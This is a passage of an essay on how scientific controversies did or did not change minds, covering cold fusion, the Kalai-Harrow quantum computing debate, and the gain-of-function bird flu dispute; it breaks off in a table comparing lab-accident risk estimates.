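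The Caltech chemists had wanted the claim to be true, but their own experiments changed their minds before they took part in any public argument. One of them, Reginald Penner, said that in the first two weeks "we believed in cold fusion 100 percent". The theorist Steven Koonin dated his serious doubts to the week before the Baltimore meeting, when Lewis had found possible errors in the heat measurements and none of the radiation counts had shown signs of fusion.

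Other laboratories had also finished important work by then. Pons and Fleischmann had reported indirect evidence of neutrons, a peak at the energy of the gamma rays given off when water captures them. Researchers at MIT recorded a genuine peak of this kind and found that Utah's was too narrow and lacked a feature that should have accompanied it. They also calculated that Utah had overestimated its neutrons by a factor of 40. A team at Georgia Tech withdrew its report of neutrons after discovering that its detector gave false readings when the temperature changed. Groups from Yale and Brookhaven, Oak Ridge, Lawrence Berkeley, Ohio State and Rochester went to Baltimore having searched for neutrons and found none at Utah's level.

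Other researchers reported confirmations. Two groups at Texas A&M and Robert Huggins at Stanford reported excess heat with heavy water but not with ordinary water. The Texas A&M groups reported 10 to 25% more heat coming out than energy going in.

*Nature* had already taken a position on 27 April, when Maddox wrote that the Utah claim was "literally unsupported by the evidence" and most likely an error. This account comes from *Gatekeeping* by Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), who are sympathetic to cold fusion and say openly that some of them work in the field.

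Congress was less doubtful. On 26 April Pons and Fleischmann appeared before a House committee, where the president of the University of Utah suggested that the government contribute at least $25 million to a cold fusion institute. Scientists with negative results also spoke, but the committee seemed receptive to the request. Lewis watched all six hours of the recording. The Caltech group then abandoned its plan to publish in a journal before saying anything in public.

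### Baltimore, 1 and 2 May

The American Physical Society added two special sessions on cold fusion to its spring meeting in Baltimore. Nearly forty people spoke, according to the society's press release *Cold Fusion, Pulsars, and Z Particles at the APS Baltimore Meeting* (1989), issued two weeks later. Pons and Fleischmann, whose claim was at issue, declined an invitation and so were not there to answer questions.

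Jones spoke first and took care to separate his own small neutron signal from the Utah claim. Koonin, who spoke after Jones's collaborator Johann Rafelski, had recalculated the natural rate at which deuterium nuclei fuse. His figure was about a hundred million times higher than earlier estimates but still far too low to matter. He had decided in advance to "hit really hard" and ended by attributing the Utah results to incompetence and perhaps delusion.

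Lewis spoke next and did more damage, because he explained how a competent chemist could have been fooled. Pons and Fleischmann had not stirred the liquid, and Caltech's replica showed that the temperature inside such a cell was uneven. They had calculated their claimed four watts out for one watt in by assuming a cell voltage that Lewis thought was about six times too low. The helium they had detected probably came from the air. Half the audience left after Lewis finished, according to Steve Kellogg, a Caltech physicist who was there. Most later speakers described further searches that had found nothing, though two groups from Argentina's atomic energy commission contradicted each other.

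The next morning nine physicists faced reporters, and Jones asked them to vote by show of hands. All but Rafelski raised their hands, which the Associated Press reported as an 8–1 vote that they were 95% confident that fusion had not produced the excess heat. New Energy Times is a partisan site, but the video frames and press reports in its *The Jones "Vote" Against Fleischmann and Pons* agree on the count. In a second vote, on neutrons, six of the nine declined to rule out that some had come from the cells in Utah or in other laboratories.

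The *New York Times* described the first vote as eight of nine physicists "calling the Utah experiment dead", a stronger claim than the one the panel had voted on. The vote was also poor evidence that the sessions had changed anyone's mind. Most of the nine had spoken at the sessions, nobody had asked for their views beforehand, and they could see each other's raised hands. Jones, who called the vote, was a competitor, and the panel did not reject his own claim on the second question.

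### Los Angeles, a week later

Pons and Fleischmann had not been at Baltimore to answer their critics, but they attended the annual meeting of the Electrochemical Society, their own profession, in Los Angeles on 8 May. Lewis was also an electrochemist, and his group was already due to present half a dozen papers there on its ordinary work. Fleischmann answered him heatedly from the floor. A bad-tempered press conference then put Pons, Fleischmann, Jones and Lewis in one room for the first time, along with supporters of both sides. Pons and Fleischmann left quickly by a side door while reporters pinned Jones and Lewis against a wall.

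But this meeting, unlike the one in Baltimore, produced a concession. Pons and Fleischmann said they no longer had confidence in their neutron measurements, though they still stood by their claim of excess heat.

MIT's work on the gamma-ray peak, which predated both meetings, is the most likely reason for the retreat, although having to face fellow electrochemists may have brought it on sooner. The retreat narrowed the dispute, since both sides now agreed that Utah had not reliably detected neutrons. But it also made the original claim harder to believe, because it left Pons and Fleischmann with a great deal of heat and even less evidence of a nuclear reaction. Neither side had changed its position on whether the cells gave out more energy than they took in, which was the question that mattered most to funders.

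### Whether Baltimore settled it

Goodstein, who disclosed that he was a friend and colleague of both Koonin and Lewis, thought that they effectively finished cold fusion on 1 May by driving it out of mainstream science. The popular memory is similar. In Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026), the science writer George Musser recalls that he was on a six-month backpacking trip when the controversy broke, and that it was over by the time he caught up with the news.

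Messinger and colleagues reject this date. In October 1989 the National Science Foundation and an electricity industry institute held a closed workshop in Washington for both sceptics and advocates. Lewis spoke there and tried to describe the measurements without taking a side. The physicist Edward Teller, a leading developer of the hydrogen bomb, argued for continuing the research as pure science. The workshop's two co-chairs told the *New York Times* that equipment faults and human error could not explain the effects.

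The Baltimore talks may well have persuaded many of the people who heard them, but the effect can't be measured because nobody polled the audience before and after. The negative results were already spreading by fax, telephone and e-mail before the meeting, and would have reached journals within months. The meeting brought them together in front of the press. When Kellogg turned on CNN after the first session, the coverage had already shifted towards the sceptics.

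Supporters of cold fusion could always dismiss a failed attempt by saying that the laboratory had the recipe wrong, but Lewis's specific account of how the Utah heat figures might be mistaken was harder to dismiss.

Messinger and colleagues fairly complain that most of those failed attempts were improvised versions of an experiment its inventors had not fully described, so they were not replications in the strict sense. Peter Hagelstein, an MIT researcher who works on cold fusion, says that Pons and Fleischmann reported heat from only 10 to 20% of their rods, while MIT tested one. If one rod in ten worked, a laboratory would need to test 22 to have a 90% chance of seeing the effect. This weakens many individual null results on heat. But the neutron calculation used Utah's own figures for its cells, so it didn't depend on replication. The complaint also weakens the early confirmations, since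 Texas A&M and Stanford didn't have the full recipe either.

### The Energy Department's two reviews

A week before the Baltimore meeting, the Energy Secretary had asked for a review. AIP's *Fusion in a Flask*, from the December 1989 issue of *Physics Today*, describes a twenty-member panel that visited six laboratories and reported that November. The panel estimated that the search had cost about $30 million in the United States. It found no convincing evidence that the cells would become a useful source of energy, or that a nuclear process had caused the reported heat. It recommended against a special programme or research centre but supported modest funding for "carefully focused and cooperative experiments".

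Norman Ramsey, a Harvard physicist and one of the panel's co-chairs, had won a Nobel Prize during the study. On the last day he threatened to resign unless the report opened with a preamble he had drafted. He wrote in it that even supporters admitted that the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so they could discount any experiment that failed to find it. The panel therefore could not say categorically that all the claims had been proved or disproved. The other co-chair, John Huizenga, later complained that the preamble had weakened the report.

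Messinger and colleagues argue that wrongly dismissing a cheap, clean energy source would do so much harm that the panel should have looked for convincing evidence against the effect before setting it aside. But no experiment could provide convincing evidence against an effect that appears unpredictably, and the same standard would protect any unreliable claim with a large enough potential benefit. Their argument does support careful, inexpensive experiments, which the panel had endorsed.

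The department reviewed the field again in 2004, at the request of researchers who still worked on it. Eighteen reviewers read a survey written by Hagelstein and other proponents, and nine of them attended a one-day meeting. The reviewers agreed almost unanimously that agencies should consider individual, well-designed proposals. A third of them were completely or somewhat convinced that the experiments showed nuclear reactions at low energies. That is far more support than the field's reputation would suggest, but it doesn't show that opinion had moved since 1989, because the reviewers were different people and the survey they read came from one side.

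### The researchers who carried on

About 250 scientists attended the fourth international cold fusion conference in Hawaii in December 1993. Pons and Fleischmann were by then working in a laboratory in France that a Toyota subsidiary had built for them, and Japan's trade ministry had committed $30 million over four years to related research. Goodstein described cold fusion researchers as a community under siege, whose members rarely criticised each other's experiments for fear of helping their enemies. Mainstream journals almost never published their papers, so outsiders did not criticise the work either.

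That month Goodstein watched an old friend, the Italian physicist Francesco Scaramuzzi, argue again for cold fusion before the physics faculty of the University of Rome. Scaramuzzi said that new experiments had answered each of Lewis's objections. He reported that excess heat nearly always appeared once there were more than 0.85 deuterium atoms for every palladium atom, which would explain many of the failures. The professors listened politely, but Goodstein could tell from their questions that they had not taken in the argument. Four years after the Baltimore meeting, both camps were surer of their positions and had mostly stopped talking to each other.

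The next serious attempt to reconcile the two camps came from Google, which belonged to neither. From 2015 it paid about 30 researchers in some 12 projects to re-examine cold fusion in private. In 2019 they reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of the effects that supporters claimed. They also said that the conditions under which supporters expected the effect were extremely hard to produce, and that nobody had yet investigated them thoroughly. They thought scientists might have dismissed the idea too early.

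Funders became more willing to support the field even though the search had found nothing. The European Union gave nearly €4 million to one project and €5.7 million to another, and cited Google's involvement in its description of the first. In 2022 ARPA-E, the US Energy Department's agency for high-risk research, put about $10 million into eight projects. The agency had described a stalemate in which researchers could not get money without a repeatable experiment, or develop one without money. Messinger and colleagues credit Google's reputation for the change.

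### Fusion with a beam

In August 2025 Kuo-Yi Chen, Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues at the University of British Columbia published a new result in *Nature*. Berlinguette was the lead author of the Google-funded report. The team fired deuterium ions at a palladium foil, a method that has produced fusion since the 1930s, then switched on an electrochemical cell that drove more deuterium into the foil from the other side. The number of fusion events rose by 15% on average (Physics World, *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target*, 2025). The preprint, *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium*, gives the uncertainty as two percentage points.

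The result shows that an electrochemical cell can raise the rate of fusion in a metal that an ion beam is already bombarding, probably because more deuterium in the foil gives the beam more to hit. It is not evidence for the excess heat reported in 1989. The team detected fusion by counting neutrons, and the apparatus produced about a billionth of a watt from 15 watts of input, according to a press summary from Nature Asia. By the calculation above, that is about 1,700 fusions a second. The 15% increase from the cell would be far too small to notice as heat. The researchers wrote in *The Thunderbird Reactor* that the apparatus, which gave the paper its name, "is not an energy-generating device".

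Two other veterans of the Google programme, Jeremy Munday of the University of California, Davis, and Thomas Schenkel of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, produced a follow-up. *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in July 2026) reports experiments that used much slower ions on palladium and titanium foils. Fusion normally becomes exponentially rarer as the ions slow down. In these experiments the rate fell in this way until the collision energy reached about 2,500 electronvolts, then levelled off. At the lowest energies it was more than 10¹⁸ times the prediction for bare nuclei, but that prediction is so close to zero that the actual rate was still many orders of magnitude too low to be a source of power.

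The plateau appeared even in foils with no electrochemical loading, and loading roughly doubled the yield. With the beam off and the electrochemical cell still running, the proton signals fell to background levels. This arrangement, which is close to the one used in 1989, showed no detectable fusion, but the team was not trying to reproduce the Utah experiment and did not look for excess heat. In Berkeley Lab's *When It Comes to Fusion, Materials Matter* (2026), team member Arun Persaud suggests the effect might someday lead to compact neutron generators for cargo screening and medicine.

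Messinger and colleagues expect conventional scientists to eventually accept the field. The new results support the broad idea that a metal can change the rate of fusion inside it. But physicists had been studying that effect with ion beams since the 1990s, and it doesn't show that Pons and Fleischmann's cells produced heat.

Researchers now disagree about what causes the plateau. Munday and Schenkel's team suspects that electrons and defects near the surface of the foil partly shield the nuclei from each other's charge. Konrad Czerski, whose group in Poland had earlier seen a similar plateau in EU-funded work, says in Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* that the shielding does not change and that deuterium in the metal is fusing at ordinary thermal energies. The two groups' measurements agree well for palladium but not for titanium.

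## Quantum computers: Kalai against Harrow

Physicists voted against cold fusion within six weeks of its announcement, but Gil Kalai and Aram Harrow argued in writing for most of 2012 about whether quantum computers could work. Nobody could yet build one of a useful size. Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thought noise would always prevent them from working. Harrow, a quantum computing researcher then at the University of Washington, saw no obstacle in principle.

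### The error threshold

A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a weighted combination of 0 and 1, called a superposition, while an ordinary bit is always one or the other. Qubits can also be entangled, so that describing each one separately leaves out part of their joint state. In 1994 Peter Shor found a way to use these properties to factor large numbers far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. But small disturbances from the qubits' surroundings or from imperfect controls can ruin a calculation.

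Ordinary computers cope with noise through repetition. If each of three copies of a bit flips with probability *p*, a majority vote is wrong only when at least two flip, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. At *p* = 1%, that is about 0.03%. Qubits also suffer phase errors, which reverse the sign of the "1" part of a superposition. Harrow (2012) explained in *Flying Machines of the 21st Century?* that spreading a qubit over three protects it against flips but roughly triples the risk of a phase error. Shor devised a nine-qubit code that corrects any error on a single qubit. Encoding each of those nine qubits again takes 81 qubits and gives more protection.

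The extra qubits and the operations that check them can also fail, so encoding helps only if errors are rare enough. Suppose 100 different pairs of faults could spoil a block of nine qubits. An error rate of *p* per qubit becomes about 100*p*² for the block. If *p* is 0.1%, the rate falls to 0.01% with nine qubits and 0.0001% with 81. If *p* is 2%, it rises to 4% with nine qubits and 16% with 81. The threshold is the error rate at which encoding neither helps nor hurts, which is 1% in this example.

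Real thresholds depend on the error-correcting code and the type of noise. In 2012 Harrow put them between one in a million and one in a hundred. Simulations in *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) give 0.7 to 0.8% for the surface code, which arranges the qubits in a grid.

The threshold theorems also assume that errors are not too strongly correlated. By late 1996, Preskill (2025) recalls in *Quantum computing in the second quantum century*, theorists had firmly established that a noisy quantum computer could efficiently imitate a perfect one if the noise met this condition and was not too strong. If two qubits each fail 0.1% of the time, they fail together once in a million tries when their errors are independent, but once in a thousand when they always fail together. A code that can repair only one fault at a time is little use in the second case. Kalai's 2012 argument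 depended on correlations of this kind.

### Kalai's conjectures

Kalai's doubts began in 2002 with a lecture series at Yale on whether the quantum computer was a miracle or a mirage. He told Quanta Magazine in *The Argument Against Quantum Computers* (2018) that the sceptical side had been "a little bit neglected". A decade after the lectures, Harrow suggested discussing Kalai's work in public, and the computer scientists Dick Lipton and Ken Regan hosted the exchange on their blog, Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP.

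Kalai stated his conjectures in the opening post, *Perpetual Motion of The 21st Century?* (Kalai and Harrow, 2012). Conjecture 1 was that an encoded qubit has some fixed minimum chance of being wrong, however many qubits the code uses. Conjecture 2 extended this to quantum systems in general. Conjecture 3 was that errors on two entangled qubits tend to occur together, and Conjecture 4 was that a highly entangled machine has bursts of errors across many qubits at once.

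Kalai also proposed Conjecture C, for "censorship", which would limit the states a quantum computer could reach. He defined a number that adds up the entanglement in every subset of a machine's *n* qubits. There are 2ⁿ subsets, so the number could grow exponentially, but he conjectured that it never grows faster than a fixed power of *n*.

Kalai believed all of this was compatible with quantum mechanics. He pointed out that experimenters could test it on small machines, since Conjecture 3 concerns only pairs of qubits. In March he predicted the same behaviour for computers with 100 qubits or fewer. Experiments could therefore refute his feasibility claim long before anyone could build a large machine.

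### Harrow's replies

Harrow granted that cost or engineering difficulties might prevent quantum computers from ever being built. His main argument against an obstacle in principle was that ordinary computers work. Many electrons in a chip jointly hold each bit, which amounts to a repetition code. If errors commonly struck a trillion electrons at once, laptops would fail too. So Kalai had to explain why phase errors would be strongly correlated when bit flips were not. Kalai replied that his conjectures ruled out only codes that protect superpositions. A repetition code can protect a 0 or a 1 without protecting superpositions of the two, and he thought this was why nature and classical computers rely on it.

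*The Quantum Super-PAC* (Harrow, 2012) describes the computer Harrow would build if he had unlimited money. It would use light and sit in interstellar space, with its gates a kilometre apart so that their errors could not be correlated. Kalai argued that the computer would make its own noise, as the concert did at Woodstock, which had been a quiet place. This is a fair point about where noise comes from, but it doesn't explain how gates a kilometre apart would fail together.

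Other specialists joined the debate. The physicist John Preskill wrote a paper proving that error correction works under stated conditions on how a computer interacts with its surroundings. He asked the sceptics for a model of those interactions that would allow reliable classical computing but rule out reliable quantum computing. This was the closest the debate came to identifying a question on which the disagreement depended. Nobody had produced such a model by the last post, where the hosts listed a version of Preskill's request as an open problem.

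### Claims that moved

Harrow and the physicist Steve Flammia challenged Conjecture C with a counterexample built from components with eight levels instead of two. It seemed feasible to make, yet Kalai's measure of its entanglement grew exponentially. In *Quantum Refutations and Reproofs* (2012), Kalai accepted that the conjecture needed reformulating and proposed two new versions. In one, noisy quantum computers could not make the states used by codes that correct many errors, where "many" might mean only two or three. In the other, they could make only states that a circuit with a small, fixed number of steps could approximate.

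*Quantum Repetition* (Harrow and Kalai, 2012) made Conjecture 1 more precise. Harrow wrote out a formal version and argued that it was absurd, since it implied that someone sliding an abacus bead to the left would have a fixed chance of accidentally putting it on the right. Kalai rejected this reading but thanked Harrow for showing that the conjecture had to specify which states it covered. In Kalai's restatement, there are always two clearly different states *ψ* and *φ* for which *d*(*F*(*ψ*), *F*(*φ*)) < (1 − *δ*)*d*(*ψ*, *φ*), where *F* is the encoding and *d* measures how easily two states can be told apart. Encoding would always make some pair of states harder to tell apart, by more than a fixed proportion *δ*, although a simple 0 and 1 could survive intact.

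Harrow gave up an argument too. In March he had said that treating the computer and everything it interacts with as one larger, noiseless quantum computer would refute Kalai's conjectures. According to Kalai, Harrow agreed after a long discussion in the comments that this didn't work.

The last exchange began in October, when Kalai used his summation in *Quantum Supremacy or Classical Control?* (Kalai and Harrow, 2012) to propose a noise model that he hoped would support the conjectures. In this model, the effects of a fault spread to earlier and later steps of the computation. Harrow worked through an example in the comments the next day. A fault displaced in this way to just after step 1 had exactly the same effect as an ordinary fault after step 3. If faults were equally likely at every step, the noise was therefore no more harmful than ordinary noise, even though it violated the assumptions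 of the threshold theorem. Kalai replied on 21 November, nearly seven weeks later.

Hardly any of this could have happened at a live event. Kalai could withdraw a formula and come back with a better one, and Harrow and Flammia had time to write a paper. Six of the posts drew 932 comments in total, some from leading researchers such as Shor and Preskill. But nobody polled the readers, and many had probably made up their minds already. *Threading the needle of mathematical consistency*, a post on the Quantum Pontiff, a blog to which Harrow contributed, admitted to "preaching to the choir".

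In their summations, Kalai called universal quantum computers "an excellent working assumption" but still thought they might be impossible. Harrow described Kalai's proposals as "pre-conjectures" that contained no specific claims about observable physics. They had narrowed several technical questions but still disagreed about whether universal quantum computers were feasible.

### Aaronson's offer

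Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing then at MIT, had commented under the opening post that a refutation would need a dramatically new picture of physics. Kalai more or less challenged him to bet money on this. Aaronson then offered $100,000 for a demonstration that scalable quantum computing is impossible in the physical world. *Quantum physicist explains $100K offer for proof scaled-up quantum computing is impossible* (Yirka, 2012) dates the offer to 3 February 2012.

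Aaronson set out the terms in his post *Whether or not God plays dice, I do*. The demonstration had to convince him, and the offer would last until his death. When a reader asked what would count as scalable, he suggested running Shor's algorithm on a few thousand qubits, or clearly beating classical computers on some problem.

Aaronson was the only judge and researched quantum computers himself, so the offer mainly showed how confident he was. An unclaimed prize for proving a technology impossible is also only weak evidence that the technology is possible, because impossibility is so hard to prove.

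### The conjectures against experiment

After the debate Kalai developed a second argument that did not depend on unusual correlations, working at first with the computer scientist Guy Kindler. They argued that ordinary noise limits small machines without error correction to calculations that classical computers can easily imitate. Kalai added that error correction needs even lower error rates, so engineers would be unable to reduce errors far enough to achieve it.

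In 2019 Google announced quantum supremacy, meaning that a quantum computer had done something beyond the practical reach of classical ones. Its 53-qubit chip had sampled the outputs of random circuits. Kalai told Yuval Boger, an executive at the quantum computing company QuEra, in an April 2026 interview that this result "directly refutes my conjecture" if it stands. He has spent much of the time since the announcement trying to show that it does not stand. *My Twenty-One Quantum Years* (Kalai, 2026) describes how he, Yosi Rinott, Tomer Shoham and Carsten Voelkmann analysed the experiment's statistics and concluded that Google's data could not be trusted to support its claims.

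Even if they are right about 2019, that alone would not save the conjecture. Aaronson counts about a dozen later experiments by other groups that point the same way. In *Scott Aaronson's View of my View About Quantum Computing* (Kalai, 2026), Kalai acknowledges that he has examined other experiments less carefully. In July 2026, in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, Aaronson wrote that such experiments had clearly been beating classical simulation for about two years. He granted that checking the quality of the samples directly seems as hard for a classical computer as faking them.

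Google's next major result tested error correction. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), by Google Quantum AI and its collaborators, compared surface codes of different distances. The distance is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the stored information without detection, so a distance-5 code can correct two errors and a distance-7 code three. Each increase of two in the distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. The distance-7 code used 101 qubits and had an error rate of 0.143% per cycle. If the improvement continued at the same pace, reaching one error in a million cycles would take a distance of 27 and about 1,450 qubits for a single encoded qubit.

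This is strong evidence against Kalai's position. His 2012 replacement for Conjecture C suggested that codes correcting two or three errors might be unreachable, and he later argued that good distance-5 surface codes in particular were unreachable (Kalai, 2022). The same paper, *Conjecture C Still Stands*, disputes the counterexample to the original conjecture that he had accepted ten years earlier.

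Google did find correlated errors in simpler repetition codes of up to distance 29. Bursts occurred about once an hour, or once in three billion cycles, and limited how far the error rate could fall. Engineers will have to deal with these bursts, but they don't look like the noise Kalai predicted, because his conjectures don't apply to repetition codes.

Progress has continued since then. At the end of 2025, Aaronson's *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* noted that several types of hardware could perform two-qubit operations with more than 99.9% accuracy. In November 2026, Hughes's *A new record in quantum error correction* reported a failure rate of 0.0005% on Quantinuum's Helios processor. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* described algorithms that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase had run on as many as 12 encoded qubits, though the researchers had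 not shown that the whole computation was fault-tolerant. In December, Rojas's *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (2026) reported a calculation on 70 encoded qubits that would have taken ordinary supercomputers years.

### Who changed their mind

Kalai told Boger that error-correcting codes were "not strong enough so far to refute my theory", but he called them progress that he had to study carefully. He also said that his argument was not ironclad and that governments should follow the scientific consensus when deciding what to fund. According to Aaronson, Kalai predicted that errors would compound faster than the accuracy of the individual gates implies, and experiments have shown otherwise. Kalai denies ever predicting this.

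Kalai has since turned Conjecture 3 into a numerical prediction that experimenters could check, though he is still waiting for someone to test it. Two-qubit operations on the best superconducting chips fail about 0.5% of the time. He expects pairs of qubits that became entangled indirectly, through other qubits, to have joint errors at a similar rate, while the standard calculation gives a rate about a hundred times lower.

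Harrow said in his summation that the debate had made him think about scepticism in a new way and wonder whether he resembled the scientists who had dismissed continental drift. It also led him to new research on noise, but he didn't become any less sure that quantum computers were possible.

The clearest case of a critic changing his mind came well before the debate. In 1994 the physicist William Unruh argued that noise would stop quantum computers after a small number of steps. In his paper on fault tolerance, Shor thanked Unruh and another critic, Rolf Landauer, for scepticism that had partly motivated the work. Harrow wrote in *Can You Hear the Shape of a Quantum Computer?* (Kalai and Harrow, 2012) that Shor's paper convinced Unruh to drop his objections.

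Aaronson credits the hardware results of 2025 for his growing optimism about how soon useful machines will arrive. In 2026 he said that Kalai's long campaign had also made him more confident that quantum computing would work, because someone so capable had tried so hard to prove it impossible and failed. Kalai replied that this was "perfectly OK", since his goal was to advance understanding even if the conclusions went against him.

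## Gain-of-function research: fifteen years of argument

Unlike the quantum computing debate, which ran for years before the hardware could test it, the bird flu debate began with completed experiments. In 2011 the virologists Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. In nature people catch H5N1 almost entirely from infected poultry, but about 60% of confirmed patients have died. People have argued ever since about whether anyone should do such work.

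### What the ferrets settled

Influenza experts had disagreed about whether H5N1 was a serious pandemic threat. After 2011 nobody could deny that a form of the virus that passes between ferrets could exist, and even critics of the work conceded this. The most persistent critics were Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who ran a health security centre in Baltimore. They made the concession in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins, argued in Undark's *Gain-of-Function Research* that no other experiment could have shown that such a virus was possible.

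The experiments did not show that the altered viruses would spread between people. Peter Palese, one of the experts who had doubted the threat, thought the question was still open because ferrets are a flawed model. Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues later compiled 240 estimates of how often infected ferrets and people pass flu to their contacts (*Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, 2015). The ferret figures explained 66% of the variation between flu subtypes in people, which makes ferrets an informative but rough guide.

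Scientists also disagreed about what the work was good for. Supporters hoped that health officials could look for the same genetic changes in wild viruses and act early, and officials at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said they had sent teams to Cambodia for this reason. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether strains flagged this way were more dangerous, because the effect of a change depends on the rest of the virus. The strain behind the 2009 pandemic, for example, lacked one of the best-known warning signs. The two also thought the work should be compared with what the same money could achieve elsewhere in flu research. Fouchier defended the work mostly for the knowledge it produced, arguing that other methods can link a genetic change to a trait but rarely prove that the change causes it. Both sides could be right, since a result can be good science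 but of little use to a health ministry.

The name was also a problem, because virologists had long used "gain of function" for a wide range of routine experiments, most of them low-risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred the term "potential pandemic pathogens", meaning new microbes likely to be both virulent and easily transmitted in people. Casadevall and the virologist Paul Duprex proposed a replacement acronym, aTRIP, which did not catch on.

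### The papers and the first pause

Kawaoka sent his paper to *Nature* and Fouchier sent his to *Science*. The editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, for a security review. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after researchers had submitted them. The board at first recommended publishing the papers with some details removed.

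In January 2012 the lead researchers and 37 colleagues defended the work but agreed to stop it for 60 days because of the "intense public debate". *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes how the researchers extended the pause by almost eight months and ended it a year after announcing it, saying that some countries had met the conditions for safe work and others were close.

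The board had meanwhile reversed itself. In early 2012, officials called its members to Bethesda, Maryland, and told them that removing details was no longer an option, so they had to choose between full publication and none. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* describes the meeting through Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had helped fund the research, argued for publication, and the board voted to publish both papers in full. Imperiale found the public health argument compelling but felt drained afterwards.

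This was the clearest change of mind in the controversy, and the argument was only part of the reason. The officials had removed the compromise that the board preferred, and Fouchier had begun to describe the virus as less frightening than his first draft suggested. Imperiale told *Science* that year that the draft had led the board to believe the virus was lethal when it spread through the air. In fact, none of the ferrets infected that way had died.

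### Two statements in one summer

The dispute revived in 2014. In May, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) published *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, which appealed to the Nuremberg Code, the post-war rules for experiments on human subjects. They argued that work endangering human life is justified only if its benefits are large enough to offset the risk and safer methods cannot provide them. Fouchier and Kawaoka objected, and Lipsitch and Galvani replied in June in *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments*.

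A run of accidents in US government laboratories followed. In June, dozens of CDC employees may have come into contact with live anthrax. On 1 July, staff found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the NIH campus. Soon afterwards, news broke that the CDC had shipped a dangerous flu virus to another laboratory by mistake.

Lipsitch helped organise a meeting that month of about 20 people, most of them academics, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Nicholas Evans, a bioethicist who had just finished his doctorate, had drafted a statement at Lipsitch's house the night before. Some attendees wanted a moratorium, and others thought that would be hostile to experiment. The Cambridge Working Group compromised on two paragraphs calling for an assessment of risks and benefits, and hundreds of scientists signed. Casadevall, who attended, credited a "huge luck element" for the attention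 the statement received, because reporters were already calling about the accidents.

Many virologists were offended. On a podcast that July, Vincent Racaniello of Columbia University announced a rival website, Scientists for Science, and said of its purpose, "we don't agree with the fact that we need a risk-benefit." His colleague Dickson Despommier wondered aloud whether the Cambridge group was "McCarthy-like". The statement that appeared online was milder, expressing confidence in existing safety standards and calling for open and constructive debate. It too drew hundreds of signatures.

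The two published statements were similar enough that Imperiale signed both. Signature counts are therefore a poor measure of how many scientists opposed an assessment, and the angrier disagreement was in remarks that neither side had put in its statement.

On 17 October the Obama administration stopped new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. The pause affected 18 of more than 250 NIH projects on such viruses. Imperiale and Casadevall objected that it had no end date and that "reasonably anticipated" was too subjective, according to CIDRAP's *Experts debate research pause, gain-of-function issues*. They also feared that the pause would delay work on animal models for MERS.

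### Two estimates, forty million times apart

The government wanted a figure for the risk, and Lipsitch and Inglesby offered one on 12 December 2014, three days before a National Academy of Sciences symposium on the subject. They started with infections among staff at US laboratories working at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels. Laboratories that handled select agents, the pathogens and toxins under the tightest federal controls, had reported four such infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory each year. Published models put the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% each year that a laboratory working on such a flu virus would start a pandemic.

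They then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected, which implies about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The article gives 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like a mistake, since it fits neither the inputs nor the final result of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Records from the NIH's own infectious disease laboratories showed a higher accident rate, with three infections in 634,500 hours, or about 1% per full-time worker per year.

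Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why their estimate might be too high, including better-protected laboratories and vaccinated staff, and invited others to challenge it. Fouchier did so six weeks later in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, using the same federal records but adjusting them for his own laboratory, to which ten people had access. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he put the rate for viruses at less than one infection over the whole period. His staff worked through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets, and worked in pairs when handling animals. The laboratory vaccinated them against H5N1, gave them the antiviral drug oseltamivir after any possible exposure, and would quarantine anyone who might have been infected.

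The table converts both chains to rates per laboratory-year. The last column is the number of times lower Fouchier's figure is at each step.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections on record | 4 in 2,044 laboratory-years | fewer than 1 in 2,044 | 4 |
| People with access | average laboratory, about 34 | 10 | 3.4 |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | no adjustment | assumed tenfold reduction | 10 |
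| Vaccination | no adjustment | 65% effective | 2.9 |
| Drugs after exposure | no adjustment | 80% effective | 5 |
| **Chance of an infection** | **0.2%** | **0.0001%** | **about 2,000** |
| Less virus shed by treated staff | no adjustment | assumed hundredfold reduction | 100 |
| Quarantine | no adjustment | one contact at most, not about 100 | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | no adjustment | halved | 2 |
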